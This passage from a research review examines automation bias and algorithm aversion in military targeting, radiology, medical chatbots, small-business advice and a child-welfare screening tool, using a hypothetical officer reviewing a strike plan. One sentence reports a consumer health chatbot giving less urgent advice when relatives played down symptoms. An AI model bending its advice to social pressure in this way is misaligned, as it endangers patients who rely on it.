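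The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large for that. Each person played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. On average, 236 cadets should therefore have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The paper's totals are 516 and 1,592. If the analysis had kept only contradictions, the totals would be about half as large.

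The aversion figure seems to include people who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept theirs. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice by cadets. About 258 of the 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and if the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, they would already have been right in about 200 of those. Most of the 229 "rejections" may therefore have been cases where the cadet and the AI agreed.

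This undermines the paper's finding that people in both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The near-identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are also little evidence of whether cadets and the public distrust algorithms equally. Kahn and colleagues caution that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. And because the advice was right only half the time, anyone who could do the task better than chance would have done best to ignore it.

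This objection does not apply to the lower rate of following wrong advice, which does not depend on the aversion count, but that rate is harder to explain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably contributed, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about human-machine teaming, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25).

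However, the cadets were also far better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the matched public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, even though the pictures were clear and there was no time limit. Many members of the public had apparently not learned the task or were not paying much attention, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart cannot catch a wrong recommendation.

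The groups still differ after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the gap in ability. The study may partly compare people who could check the advice with people who couldn't, which would make it more relevant to non-specialists and less relevant to military training.

The dates add to the difficulty, because the public took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is reasonable, but the second is doubtful for university students in their early twenties, whose understanding had probably changed more than most people's. Experience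 with chatbots could have made people more trusting or more wary, so it isn't clear which way the gap in dates would bias the result. Giving the test to civilian students now would help settle this.

The samples differ in other ways too. The cadets all came from one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. The 236 who took part were only 45 per cent of those invited, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

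Another difference suggests that the cadets considered the source of the advice. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in training, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. The matched public switched almost equally often under the two descriptions of training and testing. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' reliance had better resolution, because it tracked what they knew about the adviser's capability. This did not help them in the survey, since the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. In a real headquarters, it would help only if the tests had covered the function being used.

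### Trusting their own eyes

Australian researchers found almost the opposite of what happened in the drone experiment. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting soldiers on patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadets could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

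Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those of computer-vision software. The labels were only sometimes correct. Neither their presence nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision.

The cadets did need help. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that cadets decided correctly in about nine out of ten rifle clips but shot the stranger in about seven out of ten camera clips, even with the sharper video. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, yet they had no detectable effect.

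Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred to rely on what they could see, and that warning them about inaccurate labels may have led them to disregard the labels entirely. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's robot also said that it could be wrong and people followed it anyway. A bigger difference may be that the Australian cadets could watch the stranger throughout, whereas Holbrook's students had to remember a picture they had seen for less than a second. If so, people rely on a machine when they can no longer check the evidence themselves. But the two studies used different people and different tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only how long the evidence stays in view.

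The Australian study also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction. It does not show that cadets will always ignore them.

On this interpretation, the officer with the substation may well trust her own judgement about the computer's box around the transformer, because she can check it by looking at the picture. She has nothing to look at that would tell her about the water supply, so she may be more inclined to defer to the computer on that question, even though she is less able to check the answer.

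### A replica of a real targeting tool

The study closest to current practice is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use in targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high.

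Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. He says the study found no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars often assume the bias without testing for it. He also says that a single study has clear limitations and calls for caution.

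His complaint is fair, and the sample size and realistic interface make this an important result. But comparing approval rates for human and machine recommendations shows which source people prefer, not whether they can tell a sound target from a flawed one. A hypothetical participant who approved 60 per cent of an analyst's targets and 50 per cent of a machine's would be averse to the machine, but might still be approving the wrong targets. Rejecting the machine's advice more often is an improvement only if the rejected targets are mainly bad ones or if the machine is worse than the analyst.

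The effect of detail is similarly ambiguous. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which give reasons for a recommendation, led to more thoughtful evaluation as well as less aversion. More detail may have helped people see that a recommendation was sound, or it may simply have reassured them. An experiment that included recommendations with known flaws could distinguish between these two effects.

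The participants' greater caution about collateral damage is encouraging because it suggests they took the harm to civilians seriously. But they could react to that harm only because they knew about it. An officer with the same instincts who saw the near-zero casualty estimate for the substation would have no special reason to distrust the machine.

Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their decisions and that nobody will die, and either fact could change how they behave. Personnel who must work through a long list of targets under pressure from their superiors may be less careful than the same people answering a survey, although the moral weight of a real strike could make them more careful.

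### What officers say about trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who seldom have time for experiments. The political scientist Paul Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and reported the results in several articles. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is about trust in AI for strategic decisions. Some students at these colleges will soon command large units or advise those who do, so they are closer in rank than cadets to the people who approve plans.

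Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which each respondent reads descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can compare the answers and estimate how much each feature matters. For a related article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he varied nine attributes of military AI, including how forces would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a power of similar strength. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how it was regulated.

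Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them, and calls this a serious problem. It shows how trust and reliance can differ in practice. Officers may approve a tool they do not trust because they think that a rival will use AI anyway or that their superiors expect them to adopt it. A survey that found low trust would therefore be a poor basis for predicting that officers will reject a tool's recommendations.

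The position among cadets is similar. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed them for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues draw on that work to describe cadets as optimistic about AI but discerning about its use, and their own survey found a similar mix. The share of West Point cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial applications was about 88 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. Yet slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the matched public, the share who agreed was about 27 points higher than the share who disagreed.

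Kahn and colleagues combined seven such questions into one score for stated trust in AI. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The score did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for the other differences.

Stated attitudes are still somewhat informative. In the nine-country survey, people with more trust in AI were more likely to change their answers on AI advice, particularly when the algorithm was supposed to be well tested. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. They gave those ratings after the task, though, so some may have rated the robot as intelligent because they had just followed it. The surveys suggest that general trust has some influence on how often people follow a machine but is a poor guide to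 whether they follow it when they shouldn't. To find that out, an armed force would have to give its officers some bad recommendations and see what they did.

### Tasks with the answer on the screen

Participants in the identification experiments had to decide which of two symbols a photograph had carried, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, or whether a stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. Someone with good enough eyesight or memory could answer from what was shown on the screen, except where the researchers had hidden too much of the aircraft. This makes the experiments easy to score. It also means that any knowledge participants lacked was the kind a short guide to wing shapes could supply.

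Judging a plan requires knowledge that an officer cannot get just by looking. The officer would have to know that a substation can serve more than one user, that water pumps need power and that reserve power runs out, and then put these facts together. If she lacked even one of them, she would see no problem. The Israeli experiment came closer to this task, because participants had to weigh a strike against its expected harm to civilians, but they did not have to discover a harm that the system had left out.

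The errors in these experiments also differ from omissions in a plan. Holbrook's robot and the aircraft adviser contradicted people outright, which alerted them that something needed deciding. A plan that leaves out the water supply gives no such warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. An officer could correctly confirm that the building is a substation, that it powers the railway and that nobody lives nearby, and still miss that the plan would cut off the town's water.

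## Experiments comparing specialists and non-specialists in medicine and business

Medical researchers usually know the right diagnosis for a scan and can show the same scan to a radiologist and a doctor from another department. This lets them test whether specialist knowledge protects people against wrong advice, which the military experiments mostly could not do. Other trials, with patients and shopkeepers, test whether people without specialist knowledge can use good advice.

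### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
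|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got fewer than half of the images right. A hospital that assessed its staff only when the tool was right could hardly distinguish novices from experts, and a military headquarters would have the same difficulty.

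These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions but don't include unaided readings, so the gap reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the numbers directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. A real tool would probably also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, though that many errors should have given the radiologists more chances to become suspicious.

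*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the doctors that it came from an AI.

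The doctors received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent misdiagnosed both and another 28 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Among the other doctors, 42 per cent misdiagnosed both and 17 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Radiologists therefore diagnosed about half of these cases correctly, and the other doctors about 38 per cent. Gaube and colleagues also report that accurate advice improved performance by 40 per cent for radiologists and 38 per cent for the other doctors. If those are percentage points, the radiologists were right about 90 per cent of the time with accurate advice and the other doctors about 75 per cent.

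On these figures, the radiologists were more accurate than the others by a similar margin whether the advice was right or wrong, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered the others', despite their greater knowledge. The study is also weak evidence that some doctors are gullible by nature, because each person saw only two misleading cases. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each one right, a quarter would have got both wrong, which is close to what happened.

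The clearest difference was that radiologists rated inaccurate advice much lower in quality than accurate advice, while the other doctors marked it down by less than half as much. Of the three steps of notice, check and override, the non-specialists were worse at noticing. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Like the officers in Lushenko's surveys, they could distrust a machine and still follow its advice.

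### False alarms and missed cancers

In one small experiment, an AI's false alarms swayed less experienced readers of brain scans but not very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without the AI's markings. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without its help, but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 readings under each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

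With a false alarm, the reader at least knows where to look. She can dismiss the alarm if she can recognize a harmless kink in an artery.

It is harder to recover when an AI misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists found a median of 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was none. Eye tracking showed that in those cases they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The AI's mistake seems to have changed how they searched as well as what they concluded. A casualty estimate close to zero could cut an officer's search short in the same way, and the water pumps, unlike the cancers, are not in the image.

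### Doctors with language models

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which might make their mistakes either easier for doctors to examine or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

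Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those errors didn't affect scores on the other cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points. Use of the chatbot was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants used it, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

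The trial had no comparison group of doctors without AI training, so it does not show that the training was useless; the doctors might have done even worse without it. But a course on AI teaches people that a chatbot can be wrong, and they still need medical knowledge to tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

Checking a chatbot's sources may not protect doctors either. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but while they corrected 110 wrong answers, they also abandoned 23 right ones.

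Doctors abandoned their answers mostly when they thought a citation supported the model. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who saw support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Doctors who found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source agreed with it.

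Suppose the planning tool cites a report confirming that the substation powers the railway. The officer opens the report, finds the citation accurate and feels reassured. But the report doesn't cover the pumps, so she learns nothing about them by checking it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* separates understanding an image from deciding what to do about it. Trainee radiologists gave each breast image a BI-RADS score and chose a plan for the patient. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that they scored correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the AI. They gave a wrong score but chose the right plan in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. An operator could similarly identify a building correctly and still defer to the AI on whether to bomb it.

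Experiments with planted errors show how people react to bad advice, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is bad. In a lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help corrected 9.1 per cent of 5,264 diagnoses and made 0.6 per cent worse. The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. When the AI contradicted them on whether the share was above 25 per cent, they changed their minds in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

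### How lay users lost the right answer

These doctors all had some relevant training, but most of the people Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* had none. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

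When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The two groups were about equally accurate in deciding what to do, at roughly 43 per cent.

Part of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on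 the model.

The larger loss came afterwards, when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of all suggested conditions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked from the suggestions at random. When asked to justify a choice, one user said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

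The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have recognised the second answer as dangerous, but someone who has to ask what the symptoms mean is much less likely to.

Knowing what to mention is a large part of medical skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of them from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. The doctors knew which questions would bring out the important facts. An officer who asks a planning chatbot how to halt trains may not mention the town because she does not know it is relevant.

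Bean's group collected its data between August and October 2024, and the models it used, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. When newer models are tested on their own, the results are mixed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, whose advice was not urgent enough in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that results depend heavily on the test's format. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose one of four letters, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

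Neither test involved real patients choosing what to say and what to believe. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. An armed force that used AI to play the officer in trials of a planning tool could similarly overestimate how well real officers would perform.

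### Good and bad advice for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which people acted on AI advice with their own money. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. They gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4 on WhatsApp and the others a business guide, then surveyed sales and profits for two months.

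On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that businesses that had started below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, while those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects at once, the loss remained statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the gain did not.

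Looking for an explanation in the messages, the researchers found that strong and weak owners asked about similar topics, sent similar numbers of messages and received similar advice. A computer model trained on their questions classified owners as strong or weak no better than chance. But owners received almost two dozen suggestions on average, and the two groups seem to have acted on different ones.

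Weak owners with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than weak owners without it to describe cutting prices or spending on advertising. These generic ideas reduce profits if they don't bring in enough customers. Strong owners described more specific changes, such as stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted or finding another source of power for blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that only the strong owners could screen the advice.

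This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nobody scored the suggestions in advance as good or bad for each business, so it is hard to know whether the weak owners passed over better ones. They may have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money to try them. Low profits can also come from a bad location or bad luck, so the owner of a weak business is not necessarily unskilled. A better test would give some weak owners an experienced adviser to choose among the AI's suggestions and compare their profits with those of owners who chose alone.

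If the explanation is right, the officer with the substation should worry when a tool offers several courses of action, because leaving the choice to a person may be a weak safeguard. Bean's participants and perhaps the weaker Kenyan business owners had such a choice and gained little from it, even though the owners knew their customers and could see their takings.

### When non-specialists gain the most

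Other experiments found that the weakest performers benefit most from AI. Otis and colleagues cite earlier trials in which less productive workers improved most when using AI for tasks such as writing press releases and answering customers' messages. In medicine, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a similar result from an experiment with 117 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Correct advice with an explanation helped the non-specialists, while most radiologists were already too accurate to improve much.

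*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. For programming, *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) lists studies in which prior experience increased the benefit of AI, made no difference, or was associated with worse performance.

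Differences in how good the advice was, and in whether people had to separate good advice from bad, explain much of this conflict. When nearly all the advice is good, non-specialists gain by accepting it, while specialists gain less because they already knew most of it. When good and bad advice are mixed, people need knowledge that non-specialists lack to tell them apart. Non-specialists can therefore gain the most from a tool on average and still be the most vulnerable when it fails.

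A large review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), supports part of this account. It combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

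Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

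Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This would explain why experience helped the radiologists, and perhaps why the West Point cadets, who recognised aircraft better than the public, followed fewer wrong recommendations. In the review, the type of participant made no significant difference, but it mattered whether people were better than the machine at the particular task.

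Stronger models have not removed the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and the results from 420 papers were much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score alone. Medical trials fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and co-workers in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

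This weakens the case for relying on an operator to make a planning tool safe. On average, the experiments suggest that an operator who knows less than the tool about a matter will make better decisions with it than without it, but that her corrections will do more harm than good. The experiments also suggest some better arrangements. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that could account for this. In the 2024 review, the losses were clearest when people chose among fixed options, as an officer does when she accepts or rejects a plan.

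These averages are only a rough guide to military planning, because researchers can tell whether a person or a machine is more accurate only when they know the right answers. They can check mammogram readings, for example, by looking up which patients had cancer. But no public test shows how often tools for planning strikes on power grids overlook a town's water supply, so the officer cannot know whether she or the tool is more accurate on this point.

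## Whether people add knowledge that the system lacks

A person who is less accurate than a tool on average can still correct it if she has information the tool lacks. This is the usual argument for having a person review an AI's plan. An officer may have read this morning's report, or spoken to someone who has just left the town, while the software works from older data. The argument holds only if people have useful knowledge that the tool lacks and use that knowledge well after seeing the tool's answer. The evidence that they have such knowledge is fairly good, but they often use it badly.

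### Radiologists with the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested both parts of the argument with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both the predictions and the history. The AI used only the X-ray, as the radiologists' instructions stated.

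The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, and the researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Reading the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion, so the history seems to contain useful knowledge that the AI lacked. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without a cough. The specialists had also read the history, so part of the improvement may have occurred only because people who read the same notes tend to agree.

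The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Their estimates did move about 18 per cent closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

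Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two mistakes. One was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. By the paper's estimates, AI evidence that should have tripled a radiologist's estimated odds of disease raised them by only about a third. This mistake wastes good advice, but a person who makes no other mistake will still do better with the AI than without it.

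The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 40 per cent, and the AI then gives 30 per cent. Because 30 per cent is three times the usual rate, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's figure is based on the shadow she has already counted. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow turns out to be disease, she should lower her estimate slightly.

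In about 22 per cent of assessments, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25 per cent, the AI's evidence pointed the right way and was at least as strong as it looked, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining half or so, the evidence pointed the right way but was weaker than it looked, and the average error rose by about 3 points.

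The officer reviewing the substation could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she has read in an intelligence report that the substation supplies only the railway, and the tool then gives a casualty estimate close to zero. She may take the estimate as confirmation of the report, but it isn't independent evidence if the tool drew on the same report.

The AI alone beat 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal reasoner who combined their judgement with the AI's would have beaten 86 per cent, so the radiologists had something to add. About 48 per cent of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but Martin's reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

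Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. They would assign cases based on the AI's prediction, with the AI deciding when it is confident and radiologists deciding many of the uncertain cases. This might work for X-rays, but it would be dangerous for the substation. A tool with no data on water pumps could predict with high confidence that a strike would harm nobody, and the rule would then leave the decision to the tool.

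The AI in this experiment was an image classifier published in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their advice applies to generative AI. A newer model might also be able to read the patient's history, which would reduce what the radiologist can add.

### Averaging a fact with a guess

People also have trouble judging when to rely on their own knowledge. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by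 20 to 61 per cent.

An invented example shows why a constant weight is a problem. A tool estimates that a strike on a substation would cut off water to 1,000 people in each of two towns. An officer thinks the number is 5,000 in each. In town A, she knows that 4,000 displaced people have moved into a camp since the tool's data were collected. In town B, she is only guessing, and the tool's estimate is correct.

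| Town | Tool's estimate | Officer's own estimate | Average of the two | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where she knows about the camp | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| B, where she is guessing | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Averaging the tool's estimate with her own leaves her wrong by 2,000 people in each town. If she gives the tool three-quarters of the weight instead, she will estimate 2,000 for both, which is 3,000 too low in town A and 1,000 too high in town B. The two errors add up to 4,000 whatever fixed weight she chooses. The underestimate in town A is more serious, because it could lead a commander to approve a strike that cuts off thousands more people than he expected.

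In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked. This reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. In a third, they discouraged participants from averaging and had them adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked, which reduced error by 34 per cent. An officer using this method would start from 1,000 in both towns, add 4,000 in town A for the camp and add nothing in town B.

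The same method should prevent double counting, because it leaves out information the algorithm has already used. It is easier to apply to a camp than to an X-ray, because an officer can ask whether the tool's data include the camp, while a radiologist can't easily tell which features of an image affected the AI's answer.

### Screeners who worked around a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a tool in real work comes from a software fault. Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. Because of the fault, the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs, often zeros in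 place of the family's real history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with those they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same.

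Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label. When a case had the label only because of the fault, they investigated 57 per cent of the time and overrode the label in the other 43 per cent, though some of the families they investigated may have needed it for other reasons. Below the highest scores, there was no such clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

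De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still listen to the caller and open the original records, which contained the correct history. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The screeners apparently did not know about the fault, and they seem to have corrected many of the errors by reaching their own view of the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

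The study compares the screeners' decisions with the tool's own corrected score, so it shows that people can improve on a broken tool, but not that they would improve on a working one. What happened after the investigations gives some independent support for the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

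*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examined what information the screeners had that the tool lacked, based on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors in the same county. The tool calculated its score from administrative records, such as those of past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and mental health services. The screeners also had the current allegation, often from a teacher or relative, and could ring the caller back for more detail.

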